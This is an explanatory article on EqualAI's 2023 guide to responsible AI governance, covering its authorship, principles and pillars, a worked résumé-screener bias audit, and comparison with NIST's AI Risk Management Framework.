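# EqualAI's Insider's Guide to Designing and Operationalizing a Responsible AI Governance Framework

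## What is the guide, who wrote it, and why?

*An Insider's Guide to Designing and Operationalizing a Responsible AI Governance Framework* ("the guide") is a white paper on how companies should govern artificial intelligence. EqualAI, a US nonprofit, published it on 5 October 2023. AI governance here means the roles, rules, records and checks an organization uses to decide which AI to build, buy or use, and on what terms. The 32-page guide presents eleven principles, such as transparency, and six "pillars", the working parts of a governance system, such as documentation.

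EqualAI aimed the guide at nearly everyone who runs an organization. In *Responsible AI Summit*, a web page about the event that led to the guide, EqualAI describes the framework as "applicable to organizations of any size, industry, or maturity level". Crouse (2023) noted in *EqualAI Releases 11 Principles for Responsible AI Governance* that the guide covers all "complex AI systems currently being built, acquired and integrated". That includes more than generative AI, which was the subject of most public debate at the time, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. The guide is meant as much for a bank that buys a credit-scoring system as for the supplier that sells it.

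EqualAI defines responsible AI as AI that is "safe, inclusive, and effective for all possible end users". Axios' *Practical steps for companies to do AI right* (2023) gives a fuller version, which adds that such AI mitigates the risks of "any unintended use case". No system could literally meet this definition, because nobody can list every possible user or every unintended use. EqualAI seems to know this, since Crouse reports that the stated goal is a culture of governance and not "zero risk". The definition is more useful as a reason to check whom a system works for, an emphasis that comes from EqualAI's own history. For example, a speech recognizer that fails on some accents falls short of the definition, however good its average score.

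### EqualAI and its backers

Rob LoCascio launched EqualAI in June 2018 at the Cannes advertising festival. He had founded LivePerson, which sells customer-messaging software to businesses, and was then its chief executive. At first EqualAI aimed only to eradicate gender bias in the engineering of AI, according to LivePerson's *Business Leaders Call For New Ethical Standards Within AI* (2018). In an open letter that week, Cassell, Huffington and colleagues (2018), in *EqualAI*, called for standards and pointed out that women held under 30% of research positions worldwide. The five signatories were LoCascio, Justine Cassell of Carnegie Mellon University, the media entrepreneur Arianna Huffington, Martha Lane Fox of the British think tank Doteveryone, and Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia. LivePerson's *It's up to us to write and right the future with EqualAI* names the same five as the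 founders.

The launch announcement promised a report with practical steps for businesses by September 2018. EqualAI calls the 2023 guide its "Inaugural White Paper" in the list of announcements on its *Blog*.

Miriam Vogel became EqualAI's first executive director in December 2018 and later its president and chief executive. Vogel's background was in government rather than engineering. LivePerson's *Former White House Official and Associate Deputy Attorney General Miriam Vogel* (2018) recounts two stints at the White House and a post at the Justice Department, where Vogel led the creation of implicit bias training for federal law enforcement. The guide tells companies not to wait for the government, but when it appeared Vogel also chaired the National AI Advisory Committee, which the Commerce Department set up to advise the president. The guide is not an official document, though Vogel's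 position may have helped to attract the right participants.

EqualAI gets at least some of its money from companies. LivePerson's *Business leaders commemorate anniversary of EqualAI and its new leadership role* (2022) calls EqualAI independent and says that corporate members from the tech industry support it. It names LivePerson, Verizon and the software firm SAS as members, and quotes LoCascio on LivePerson's "investing in" the organization. A later, undated list in EqualAI's *Membership* includes Amazon Web Services (AWS), PepsiCo, SAS, Verizon, M&T Bank, Starbucks and Priceline. Every membership tier includes reserved invitations to the Badge Program, where the guide began.

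### Seven meetings and a summit

The Badge Program is EqualAI's certification course in AI governance for senior executives, run in collaboration with the World Economic Forum. According to *EqualAI Releases a Report Containing Six Pillars of Responsible AI Use*, the guide came from seven meetings in the program, where executives discussed best practices with people from government and civil society. EqualAI describes the guide as the result of its first Responsible AI Summit, in 2023. The two accounts are compatible because EqualAI treats the summit as the culmination of the course.

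The first meeting was probably in May 2023, but the date is not certain. The article on the six pillars puts it at "last May", which in a piece about an October 2023 publication would normally mean May 2023. Seven meetings, a summit and a 32-page paper would then all fit into about five months. But the Badge Program is older than that. EqualAI's *Kathy Baxter, Principal Architect of Ethical AI Practice for Salesforce* (2022), an announcement from July 2022, already mentions Baxter's teaching in it, and in a March 2023 press release from EqualAI (2023) LoCascio said that LivePerson staff had earned the certificate. May 2023 can therefore only be the start of one round of the course. If the writer meant the start of the course itself, May 2022 fits better.

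EqualAI published a program of seven sessions, four with "bias" in the title, for the cohort due to start in September 2023. That cohort came too late to shape the guide, but earlier cohorts probably had similar sessions. Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, was to teach an "ethical matrix" for creating AI. Baxter would cover how to judge whether an AI feature is safe to launch, and Jen Gennai of Google and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft would go through tools for detecting bias. Other sessions dealt with lawyers and policy, and the policy speakers included Reva Schwartz of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency behind the government's voluntary framework for AI risk.

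### What "co-authored" meant

Crouse reports that executives from nine companies co-authored the guide: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Salesforce, AWS, Verizon, SAS, PepsiCo, LivePerson and the defense contractor Northrop Grumman. EqualAI also uses the word "co-authored", but this does not mean that the nine companies drafted and signed a common standard.

The other descriptions are more modest. Axios called the guide a collection of the most effective techniques that participants in the program used. Mike Tang, a computer scientist at Verizon who attended, spoke of companies with similar views meeting to discuss and learn from each other. "Co-authored" most likely means that individual executives supplied practices and agreed on a framework in the meetings and at the summit, while EqualAI assembled and published the result. A contributor's job at Microsoft or PepsiCo is not evidence that the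 company runs its AI governance this way. EqualAI does ask companies for a commitment in its member statement, but there it cites NIST's framework as an example of best practice.

Six contributors discussed the guide on two episodes of EqualAI's podcast, both titled *How can companies responsibly integrate AI into their businesses?* Part 1 featured Tang, Diya Wynn of AWS and Catherine Goetz of LivePerson, all graduates of the Badge Program. Part 2 featured Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind, Reggie Townsend of SAS and Victoria Espinel, who heads the software trade association BSA. EqualAI introduced Townsend and Espinel as its advisers who had guided the program's participants.

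The table lists each organization's ties to EqualAI, as recorded in the membership list, the announcements already mentioned and *Leadership*, EqualAI's undated list of board members and senior advisers.

| Organization | Contributor on the podcast | Ties to EqualAI |
|---|---|---|
| LivePerson | Catherine Goetz | Launched and funded it; corporate member; two board seats |
| SAS | Reggie Townsend | Corporate member; Townsend on the board |
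| Verizon | Mike Tang | Corporate member by August 2022 |
| AWS | Diya Wynn | Corporate member (date of joining unclear) |
| PepsiCo | – | Corporate member (date of joining unclear) |
| Salesforce | – | Kathy Baxter on the board from July 2022 |
| Google DeepMind | Dawn Bloxwich | No seat or membership listed; a Google executive on the course program |
| Microsoft | – | No seat or membership listed; an executive on the course program |
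| Northrop Grumman | – | No seat or membership listed |
| BSA (not among the nine companies) | Victoria Espinel | Espinel a senior adviser |

Six of the nine companies had a formal tie to the publisher, though AWS and PepsiCo may have joined after October 2023. These ties aren't hidden, and the title includes the word "insider." People who run AI programs inside large companies know which controls a product team will accept, which outside critics often don't. But they also work for firms that sell AI or depend on it, so they have reason to prefer duties that a company sets for itself. Civil society took part in the meetings, and O'Neil is a critic of careless algorithms. Yet all nine co-authoring organizations are companies, and the only podcast guest from outside them leads an industry association.

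### From reducing bias to running a system

Before the guide, EqualAI had a shorter, five-step framework for companies that wanted to reduce bias in their AI. Two of the steps were more about people than software. "Invest in the pipeline" meant supporting groups such as Girls Who Code, because EqualAI believed that homogeneous engineering teams are more likely to produce biased algorithms. "Hire and promote with your values" meant training staff to recognize implicit bias, drawing candidates from a broad range of backgrounds, and keeping humans involved in decisions when a company uses AI to hire or dismiss people.

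The remaining three of the five steps deal with the product. To "evaluate your data", a company asks how representative a dataset is, whether the model accounts for biases and how accurate its predictions are. To "test your AI", it checks the system routinely, because a system fed new data can pick up new biases. To "redefine the team", it works out which groups were missing from its developers and its data, then has people from those groups test the product before release.

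Suppose a retailer is about to buy software that ranks job applicants. Under the five steps, it would ask about the training data, look for skewed results and let under-represented applicants try the tool. These steps are sensible, but they don't make anyone responsible for deciding whether to buy the software, recording why, or switching it off two years later. The guide is largely about assigning those responsibilities. It calls for one senior executive with final responsibility, a committee that holds that executive to account, written processes and continuing measurement. Crouse adds that companies might tie pay and promotion to work on reducing AI risk.

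Crouse's list of principles and pillars includes some of the older framework, notably human oversight and the involvement of under-represented groups. It omits the pipeline step, under which companies would help change who enters the field.

The change was already under way in 2022, when Vogel and Kay Firth-Butterfield, then the World Economic Forum's head of AI, wrote an article for the Forum. They still pointed readers to EqualAI's five "pillars", but they also wanted heads of personnel to report where their companies used AI and general counsel to think about lawsuits. In July of that year, EqualAI described its purpose as reducing unconscious bias "through the development of responsible AI governance". When it later joined the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits, it described itself as helping institutions put governance frameworks into practice and did not mention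 bias.

EqualAI's publications have moved in the same direction. A 2024 summit on the difficulties of carrying out such frameworks led to *Steps Toward AI Governance* (Yeung, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which the research organization RAND published. In its *AI Governance Playbook* (2026), EqualAI addresses corporate boards and promises a blueprint for "safeguarding against liability".

### The case for acting early

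In the guide's 2023 executive summary, EqualAI observes that there is no national or global consensus on standards for AI governance, and that none is imminent. It argues that organizations "cannot wait for the regulatory and litigation landscape to settle" because the potential harm and liability are too great. Vogel told Axios more bluntly, "If you wait a year or two, it's too late."

The argument rests on two claims that are slightly in tension: the law already applies to AI, and nobody yet knows what the settled standard will be. Vogel made the first point to Potter (2023), in *Companies establish standards to build trust in artificial intelligence*, noting that many current laws apply and warning of "litigation, prosecution, or above-the-fold terrible headlines". If both are true, a company has good reason to start now, since an injured customer can sue before Congress acts, but it has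 no assurance that a court or regulator will accept the guide's version of good practice. Early governance lowers the odds of harm and leaves a record of care, but it does not guarantee protection from liability. Vogel's deadline of a year or two should not be taken too literally, since it ran out in 2025 and EqualAI's 2026 playbook for boards opens its case with "The Time Is Now".

EqualAI also makes a commercial argument. Vogel told Potter that following the framework is "a competitive advantage" because it builds trust among employees and consumers. As evidence, EqualAI cites a January 2023 study by Cisco, the networking equipment maker. According to Crouse, the study found that 60% of consumers were concerned about how organizations use AI and 65% had lost trust in organizations over their AI practices.

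The figures are right, but they come from Cisco's 2022 Consumer Privacy Survey. Cisco repeated them, crediting that survey, when it released a study of companies' privacy programs in January 2023. The 65% figure is in the survey's original October announcement, Cisco's *Consumers want more transparency on how businesses handle their data* (2022). The survey collected anonymous answers from 2,600 adults in 12 countries, according to Cisco's *Data Transparency and Its Impact on Customer Trust* (2022). The January study polled 3,100 security professionals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DataPrivacyWeek*. Cisco's *Generation Privacy* (2023) reports similar results for consumers, with 62% concerned about business use of AI and 60% whose trust it had eroded.

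The distrust was real, but a survey of attitudes cannot show that governance fixes it. Testing that would require comparing companies that adopted a framework with similar ones that did not, or following the same customers before and after, and looking at what they bought as well as what they told a pollster. Most customers will never see a company's internal review process, so it would be odd for them to reward it.

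Cisco's own results give some reason for doubt. When the survey asked consumers what would make them more comfortable with AI, the top answer was a chance to opt out. A company could follow the guide's advice on committees and documentation without offering an opt-out. In the January study, 96% of the security professionals said their organizations already had processes for responsible AI. They may have been exaggerating, but if they were right, a majority of consumers had lost trust despite those processes.

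## What does the guide tell a company to do?

The guide tells a company to first find out where it uses AI and where it expects to. In a passage that Crouse quotes, it then tells the company to "develop AI principles that align with the organization's values" and set up a process to support them. EqualAI offers eleven principles for the company to draw on and six pillars as a plan for the process.

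The survey can reveal uses of AI that executives don't know about. In Heidrick & Struggles' *Building trust in AI systems and AI systems that deserve our trust* (2025), a podcast interview by an executive search firm, Vogel cited a poll in which 82% of human resources (HR) professionals said they used AI products in their HR systems. In the same poll, 52% of general counsel and chief legal officers and 17% of chief executives thought so. A chief executive who doesn't know that the company's hiring software uses AI will probably overlook it when writing principles.

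### The eleven principles

The names in this table come from Crouse's list. The grouping, the plain wording and the last column are interpretation, not EqualAI's.

| What it governs | Principle | In plain words | Value or practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of people | Preservation of privacy | Protect people's data | Value |
| Treatment of people | Human-oriented focus | Design around the people who use the AI or live with its results | Value |
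| Treatment of people | Respect for individual rights and societal good | Consider harm to individuals and to society | Value |
| Treatment of people | Prioritize fairness through accountability | Make someone answer for unfair results | Value, with a practice attached |
| Qualities of the system | Transparency | Be open about where the company uses AI and how it works | Value |
| Qualities of the system | Rewarding robustness | Favor systems that hold up in unfamiliar conditions | Value, with a practice attached |
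| Qualities of the system | Open innovation | Exchange ideas with people outside the company | Value |
| Qualities of the system | Continuous innovation and review | Keep improving the system and rechecking it | Practice |
| Qualities of the system | Human-in-the-loop | Have people oversee the AI's decisions, with power to intervene | Practice |
| Conduct of the workforce | Enlist employees' involvement | Give staff a part in how the company adopts AI | Practice |
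| Conduct of the workforce | Professional development | Train staff | Practice |

"Rewarding robustness" presumably means rewarding the teams that build or choose robust systems. A robust system keeps working when its inputs differ from the ones its makers tested, as when a résumé screener receives a résumé with a foreign degree or a five-year career break. "Open innovation" usually means exchanging ideas and technology with outsiders in business writing, but some readers will take it to mean open-source software. The business meaning fits better here, since the guide itself came from executives exchanging practices in the Badge Program without publishing any code.

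The difference between values and practices matters because a company can easily check its practices, for example by counting how many employees it has trained, but not a value such as respect for societal good. Vogel, quoted by Crouse, says that agreeing on principles lets organizations "operationalize their values by setting rules and standards". For privacy, the guide sets such a rule itself, recommending that organizations without general policies to protect data and its owners adopt them and make sure they cover AI. Some of the principles also repeat the pillars. A company that has put the sixth pillar, on metrics and reevaluation, in place is already doing much of what the principle of "continuous innovation and review" calls for.

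### Six pillars and a résumé screener

An ordinary purchase can illustrate the pillars, though the example is not from the guide: a company buys software that ranks résumés and advances the best to a recruiter. In its 2026 playbook for boards, EqualAI puts résumé screening first among the HR uses of AI and warns that a system involved in employment decisions may count as "high risk".

The first pillar is responsible AI values and principles. The company needs a written statement that people can use to settle disagreements. Senior leaders have to stand behind it, and Crouse reports that board or C-suite support is among the guide's key steps. Here the statement might say that the company's tools must work as well for women as for men and that a person makes every hiring decision. The second principle would give the company a reason to refuse if the supplier offered to switch on automatic rejection.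 Without a statement, the recruiting department will judge the tool by the hours it saves, the lawyers will judge it by the risk of a lawsuit, and the company will have no agreed way to choose between them.

The guide is most specific on the second pillar, accountability and clear lines of responsibility. EqualAI calls the person with final responsibility, preferably a senior executive, the "tier 1 authority". This person needs "the leadership skills needed to make difficult decisions that may be unpopular", which could include cancelling a launch. Vogel told Heidrick & Struggles that the job belongs in the C-suite because AI raises questions about budgets, priorities and integration that companies too often leave to "the IT help desk".

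The committee that holds this executive to account needs people with their own standing, such as the general counsel, because it is unlikely to overrule anything if every member works for the executive. EqualAI's later playbook suggests a cross-functional committee that reports regularly to the board. In the example, the company makes its chief risk officer the tier 1 authority rather than the head of HR, who bought the tool to fill vacancies faster. Dalhousie University's *Responsible AI by Design*, which works through a similar hiring case, lists "No one owns it", slow fixes and finger-pointing as the signs that accountability has failed.

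EqualAI also wants all employees to feel that they are "on the front lines of detecting potential harms", and it wants companies to encourage and reward them for promoting safety. This makes sense because a recruiter who sees a hiring tool's shortlists every morning may notice a problem months before the chief risk officer does.

Besides the pay and promotion incentives already mentioned, Axios lists bonuses as a way to involve employees outside the technical teams. A bonus for every quarter without an AI incident conflicts with the guide's advice to empower employees to raise concerns, because it rewards them for keeping quiet. Paying for reports that lead to a fix fits that advice, though the company will also get some trivial reports.

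The third pillar is documentation. Vogel told Heidrick & Struggles that many people inside a company, and probably at other companies too, will handle an AI system, so people should record what they tested, how they defined it and when. They can then return to the question "for whom could this fail?"

The team buying the résumé screener opens a file before anyone signs the contract. The file holds the tool's version number, the jobs the company will use the tool for, the supplier's answers about its training data, and any test results. The team should also write down what nobody tested. If the supplier tried the tool only on applicants for office jobs, a manager who wants to use it for warehouse jobs two years later needs to know that, and by then the people who bought it may have left.

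The fourth pillar is defined processes, which means that each AI system goes through fixed steps within the company, with known points at which someone can stop it. The Spanish telecoms company Telefónica had such a process before the guide existed, and Vogel and Firth-Butterfield pointed to its AI principles in their 2022 article for the World Economic Forum. According to *Towards organizational guidelines for the responsible use of AI* (2020), Telefónica's employees fill in an online questionnaire when they design, develop or buy an AI system, and the company logs every questionnaire. If the answers reveal a problem, the employee discusses it with a colleague who serves as a "Responsible AI Champion". Unresolved cases go to a team of experts from several disciplines, and then to the company's Responsible Business Office.

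This arrangement helps because a worried employee always knows whom to ask next. Without it, raising a problem takes courage and good connections. The company in the example copies the questionnaire and adds a rule that the chief risk officer must approve the screener before anyone can switch it on. It should not expect to have all this ready in time for the purchase, because a department can buy software in weeks, while Vogel said that setting up AI governance can take 18 months to two years.

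The process also has to give people the power to intervene. Axios quotes the guide's aim of "human input and oversight into all stages of AI decision-making". EqualAI reasons that holding people accountable makes clear that "humans bear ultimate responsibility for an AI system's output", and that this builds trust. But a recruiter who sees only a ranked list of names has little basis for questioning the ranking. To oversee the tool effectively, the recruiter needs access to the résumés it rejected, time to read them, and the authority to advance an applicant without asking permission. Someone more senior must be able to turn the tool off.

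The fifth pillar is multistakeholder reviews, in which the company asks people outside the project team to examine the system. Crouse's list specifies underrepresented and marginalized communities, and Axios adds that companies should seek feedback from external stakeholders on how they deploy AI. EqualAI's older five-step framework was more demanding because it had such groups test the product before release.

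In the example, the HR department invites a group that helps parents return to work, a disability organization and some recently hired employees to submit test résumés. The parents' group might find that the tool marks applicants down for career breaks, which a team with no experience of them could easily miss. The reviewers write down their findings, and the project team answers each one in the file. Neither Crouse's nor Axios' account describes a veto for outside reviewers. The written answers are useful because, without a veto, a company could listen to the reviewers, change nothing and still say it had held a review.

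The last pillar is metrics, monitoring and reevaluation. Someone has to choose what to measure, measure it on a schedule, and compare the result with a level the company set in advance. Vogel described this stage as "audit, reiterate, audit, reiterate", because AI systems pick up new patterns over time. Even a hiring tool that never changes can go wrong when the company starts advertising a different kind of job. Boards seem to neglect this pillar the most. EqualAI's playbook reports that 36% of boards have adopted a formal AI governance framework, but just 6% have established AI metrics for management reporting.

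### What happens when the numbers look bad

The company pilots the screener on 500 applicants. The screener advances 90 of 300 men, or 30%, and 40 of 200 women, or 20%. The women's rate is 0.67 times the men's, which triggers a review because the company had decided beforehand to review any ratio below 0.8. It took that threshold from the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in US employee-selection guidelines from 1978. To reach 0.8, the screener would have had to advance 48 women.

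The HR analyst who calculated the results reports them to the head of HR and the chief risk officer the same day. The chief risk officer pauses the tool, and recruiters go back to reading résumés themselves. The committee hears about it that week and asks whether the pause was right and why nobody found the problem before the pilot. The company also tells the supplier, which may have other customers with the same problem.

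The file now gets a new entry. It gives the version of the tool, the dates, the four counts, the ratio and the trigger, then who paused the tool and why, which options they considered, and what result would allow a restart. Without the counts, a later reader couldn't check the ratio or work out whether the gap was likely to be chance. (It probably wasn't. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap this large in either direction would turn up about once in 80 pilots.)

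Dalhousie University's example follows a similar course. A team finds a gender skew during the pilot of a hiring model. The model's owner pauses it, documents the decision and approves rebalancing the data and changing a threshold to fix the skew. A risk committee reviews the evidence and logs the decision in a register. A company that bought its tool has fewer options, because it usually can't retrain the supplier's model. It also can't set a lower passing score for women, because US civil rights law forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by sex.

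The company could keep the tool and have recruiters read all 370 résumés it rejected. At five minutes each, that takes about 31 hours, which may cancel out the reason for buying the tool. The company could also lower the passing score for everyone, wait for the supplier to deliver a new version, or stop using the tool. Stopping has risks too, because recruiters also have biases, and theirs are harder to measure.

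This is why it makes sense for EqualAI to reject "zero risk" as the goal. The reason Crouse reports is that zero risk isn't truly possible. The example shows another reason. If the official goal were zero, the chief risk officer could never approve any option, and people would be tempted to describe the remaining risk as nothing. Once the company admits that some risk will remain, a named person has to say how much, accept it and check on it later. But EqualAI's preferred goal, a culture of governance, is hard to audit. A company can also use "zero risk is impossible" as an excuse for a risk it could have removed cheaply.

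### What the guide leaves to the company

The imaginary company chose the trigger of 0.8. The principles and pillars don't specify a number, and any number involves a trade-off. Suppose the tool treated men and women alike and advanced 26% of each. In a pilot of this size, the ratio would still fall below 0.8 about 8% of the time by chance. With only 30 men and 20 women, it would do so about a third of the time. A strict trigger therefore causes many false alarms in a small company, while a loose one misses real bias, so somebody has to decide which mistake is worse.

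The choice of metric can matter even more than the threshold. The tool rejected 70% of the men and 80% of the women. If the company had divided the men's rejection rate by the women's, the ratio would have been 0.875 and the same pilot would have passed. The company could also look only at qualified applicants. Suppose recruiters judged 100 of the men and 50 of the women to be qualified, and the tool advanced 75 of those men and 36 of those women. The rates would be 75% and 72%, for a ratio of 0.96. The tool would pass on this metric too, but if the recruiters themselves underrate women, the metric would hide bias against them.

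These choices remained difficult after the guide came out. Yeung and colleagues record that EqualAI devoted part of its 2024 summit to lessons from setting and evaluating metrics for AI governance. In its 2026 playbook, EqualAI tells boards that companies still "lack the clear, straightforward benchmarks" found in other areas of regulation, and it leaves each company to define its own acceptable level of risk.

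The principles can also conflict. To check whether the tool treats men and women fairly, the company has to know which applicants are women, but collecting that data intrudes on their privacy. For transparency, the company might tell rejected applicants how the tool scored them, but the supplier may regard that as a trade secret, and applicants who know the scoring can tailor their résumés to it, which makes the tool less robust. The guide lists the eleven principles without ranking them. The tier 1 authority can settle a conflict, and the documentation pillar means the reasons are recorded, but the executive still has no rule for deciding which principle should take priority.

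EqualAI leaves so much open because it thinks a framework should fit each company's values and the ways it already uses AI. This is reasonable, since a ratio of selection rates makes sense for hiring but not for software that predicts when a delivery truck will need new brakes. EqualAI also wanted the framework to work for organizations of any size and industry, and a guide with fixed thresholds would have had to be much longer or much narrower.

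The argument is weaker for a single use of AI. Many companies screen résumés, and EqualAI could have suggested a starting metric and a minimum sample for that task without binding anyone. Without those suggestions, two companies could buy the same screener and get the same 90 men and 40 women, yet one could pause the tool while the other chose to compare rejection rates and kept using it. Both could show that they had an accountable executive, a committee, a complete file and a metric set in advance.

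## How does the guide relate to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework?

A company that wants more detail than the guide offers can turn to the US government's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, which NIST published in January 2023, about eight months before the guide. The framework covers nearly the same topics and is for organizations of any size and sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Like the guide, it is voluntary. Congress told NIST to write the framework, and NIST took public comments on two drafts, while the guide came out of a course for executives.

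EqualAI has long recommended NIST's work alongside its own. In a 2022 article for the World Economic Forum, Vogel and Firth-Butterfield listed the two organizations' frameworks together, while NIST's was still a draft. Press accounts of the guide don't report what it says about NIST. The best evidence of how EqualAI saw the relationship is that Vogel told Axios, on the day the guide came out, that NIST's framework gets companies "a lot of the way on operationalization, but not all of the way". Operationalization means turning principles into routine work.

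### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

The framework's core is a list of 72 outcomes, statements of what should be true in a well-run organization. NIST sorts them into four functions and lets each organization choose which to pursue. It also publishes an online companion, the AI RMF Playbook, with suggested actions for each outcome.

Govern covers the policies, roles and culture that apply to all of an organization's AI. Two of its outcomes are that executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risks and that the organization keeps an inventory of its AI systems. The inventory is much like the survey of AI uses that the guide recommends as a first step.

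Under Map, an organization works out a single system's purpose, who will use it, whom it affects and which laws apply. It also documents the financial and other harm that the system's errors could cause. For the résumé screener in the earlier example, this would include good applicants never getting an interview. NIST expects Map to give the organization enough information for an initial decision on whether to go ahead with the system. The company might conclude at this point that it doesn't need AI for the task.

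Measure means testing for the risks identified in Map. One of its outcomes is that the organization evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results, as the imaginary company did in its pilot.

The Manage function covers deciding what to do with those results. One outcome is that people have the means, and clearly assigned responsibility, to override or switch off a system that isn't performing as intended. The chief risk officer's decision to pause the screener falls under Manage.

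NIST expects most organizations to start with Govern, move to Map and then to Measure or Manage, and repeat the cycle as the system and its uses change.

### The pillars and the functions

The matching in this table is interpretation, not EqualAI's or NIST's. The last column draws on both the framework and its Playbook.

| Pillar in the guide | NIST function it mostly serves | A matching NIST outcome | Where NIST has more detail |
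|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI values and principles | Govern | Policies reflect the characteristics of trustworthy AI | Explains seven characteristics and how they can conflict |
| Accountability and clear lines of responsibility | Govern | Executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risks | Separates the people who test a system from those who build it |
| Documentation | Govern | Teams document the risks and potential impacts of their AI | Lists 13 kinds of information to record |
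| Defined processes | Govern | The organization has a way to decide how much risk management a system needs | Covers failures in suppliers' systems and the safe retirement of old ones |
| Multistakeholder reviews | Govern | The organization collects and uses feedback from outside the project team | Suggests ways for affected people to contest a result |
| Metrics, monitoring and reevaluation | Measure | The organization evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results | Has separate outcomes for safety, security, privacy and other risks |

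Five of the guide's six pillars mostly serve Govern, as one would expect from a guide to governance. None mostly serves Map or Manage, though some of the advice supports those functions. Documentation records a system's context, which is part of Map, and the power to intervene is part of Manage. Still, a company could appoint an executive, form a committee and keep a complete file on its résumé screener without first asking whether it should use AI to screen résumés.

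### Was Vogel right?

The guide's best-known recommendation, a named senior executive with final responsibility, is only partly an addition to NIST's framework. In the Playbook's chapter on *Govern*, the framework's first function, NIST notes that some organizations give authority, staff and money to "a designated officer" who looks after their AI, and it suggests board committees for oversight. NIST has edited the Playbook since 2023 (its reading lists now include work from 2024), so some of this advice may be newer than the guide, but the outcome on executive leadership was in the framework from the start. EqualAI turned one option among many into a firm recommendation, with a committee to hold the executive to account.

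The guide's advice on incentives is a clearer addition to the NIST framework. NIST recommends policies that "incentivize" a safety-first mindset and cooperation with legal and compliance staff, but doesn't specify the incentive. The guide is more practical because it suggests pay, promotion and bonuses.

Like the NIST framework before it, the guide rejects "zero risk" as a goal. NIST warned that trying to eliminate all risk "can be counterproductive in practice" because it wastes resources that an organization needs for its most serious problems. NIST also recommended a culture of risk management, which is close to the guide's stated goal. EqualAI may have borrowed this approach from NIST, or both may have taken it from ordinary risk management.

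NIST gives several practical details that are missing from the published accounts of the guide. Its Playbook suggests whistleblower protections and ways for people to opt out, which consumers in Cisco's survey wanted more than any other option. It also warns against "participation washing", in which an organization consults affected people for show. Under NIST's advice, the company in the résumé screener example would tell the parents' group and the disability organization before the multistakeholder review what the review is for and how it will use their comments.

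The gap between the guide and the NIST framework is widest on measurement. NIST cautions that metrics can be oversimplified or gamed, that a supplier may measure risk differently from its customer, and that results from a controlled test may not hold in real use. It adds that a system whose predictions are fairly balanced across groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. A résumé screener could pass the four-fifths test and still shut out applicants who can't use its upload form.

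NIST also calls for a human baseline, a measure of how well people do the same task. The imaginary company compared its tool's results for men and women, but it never did the same for its recruiters. If the recruiters would have advanced 30% of the men and 15% of the women from the same pool, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would be 0.5, worse than the tool's 0.67. The tool would still have a problem, but pausing it and going back to recruiters would make the outcome for women worse.

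For Measure, NIST's Playbook suggests tracking specific statistics, such as how often bugs occur, how severe they are, and how long the organization takes to respond to and repair them. Ben Winters and Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, describe the contents of Measure as "Actionable Instructions" in the subtitle of their article *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (2023).

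Vogel's remark is therefore fair to the framework itself, which mostly describes results and leaves the method open, but less fair to the framework and Playbook together. A company using both is more likely to have too much advice than too little. The guide helps by choosing a few things to do first. Catherine Goetz of LivePerson, one of its contributors, praised it for "mapping out a step-by-step of how an organization can get started", according to *EqualAI Releases a Report Containing Six Pillars of Responsible AI Use*. Goetz was not a neutral judge, but showing companies how to start does seem to be the guide's real advantage over a list of 72 outcomes.

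The guide didn't specify whether the company should set its trigger at 0.8 or 0.9. The NIST framework wouldn't have either, since NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance".

NIST has since done more practical work. In July 2026, it released draft guidance and templates for the documentation that organizations publish about their AI. The following month, it released a draft method for designing tests of AI systems. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes four stages for building an evaluation around an organization's own objectives instead of using a one-size-fits-all test. If NIST completes both drafts, companies will need the guide less for documentation and metrics.

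### EqualAI's tools for applying NIST's work

EqualAI launched its algorithmic impact assessment in March 2023, before the guide. An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured set of questions about whom an AI system may affect and how, which an organization answers before and during the system's use. In the launch announcement, EqualAI (2023) presented the tool as a way to carry out NIST's guidance on "identifying and managing bias in AI". That wording matches the title of a separate 2022 NIST publication on bias, co-written by Reva Schwartz, a speaker in the Badge Program.

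The publication on bias is narrower than the framework. It divides bias into three kinds: systemic bias in institutions and society, statistical bias in data and algorithms, and human bias in how people interpret a system's output. A company that buys a résumé screener could have all three. Its past hiring may have favored men, the supplier's data may include few people who took career breaks, and recruiters may trust a high ranking too readily. Asking about each kind would help the company find these biases, but wouldn't cover other risks in the framework, such as security.

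EqualAI now describes the tool as "aligned with" the whole framework, though this is EqualAI's own judgment. A company can check how well it is using any such assessment against some of NIST's advice in the Playbook, which is to repeat the assessment as the system changes, include the people the system may affect, and watch for conflicts of interest in the team under assessment.

The second tool is the *AI Governance Playbook for Boards*, which EqualAI released in January 2026 in partnership with the law firm WilmerHale. It has four steps. Directors first find out where the company uses AI, including uses it never authorized, and which uses are high risk. They then decide how the board will oversee AI, check that management has suitable protocols, and arrange training for themselves and the staff.

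The third step follows NIST most closely. EqualAI lists protocols under Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and some of the wording is close to NIST's own. The protocols include an inventory of AI systems, a go/no-go decision before deployment, incident reporting and a plan for retiring old systems. EqualAI calls the four headings "pillars", which may confuse readers of the 2023 guide, since that guide has six pillars of its own. The guide appears in the list of further resources, but its pillars don't organize the protocols.

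The board playbook is more flexible than the guide about who should be in charge. EqualAI thinks existing channels may be enough where AI has little effect on the business, but suggests considering a dedicated committee or an executive for AI risks where the effect is significant. The playbook also covers the risk that a company that exaggerates what its AI can do may face claims under consumer protection or securities law.

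### When laws refer to NIST

EqualAI told boards in January 2026 that even states with AI laws had generally avoided defining "safe AI" and were instead pointing to recognized standards, including NIST's framework and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. These references give NIST's voluntary framework legal weight, because a company may have to explain to a regulator how its practices compare with the framework.

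One of EqualAI's two examples is Colorado's AI Act, which it says requires certain risk assessments to align with NIST's framework and ISO 42001. The Act as passed in 2024 was somewhat looser. It required companies that use high-risk AI to have a reasonable risk management program, judged against the latest version of NIST's framework, ISO 42001 or an equivalent. Colorado had postponed the Act until the end of June 2026, so companies did not yet have to comply when the board playbook appeared. The legislature could still change the law before then, so companies would need to check the current text before relying on this provision.

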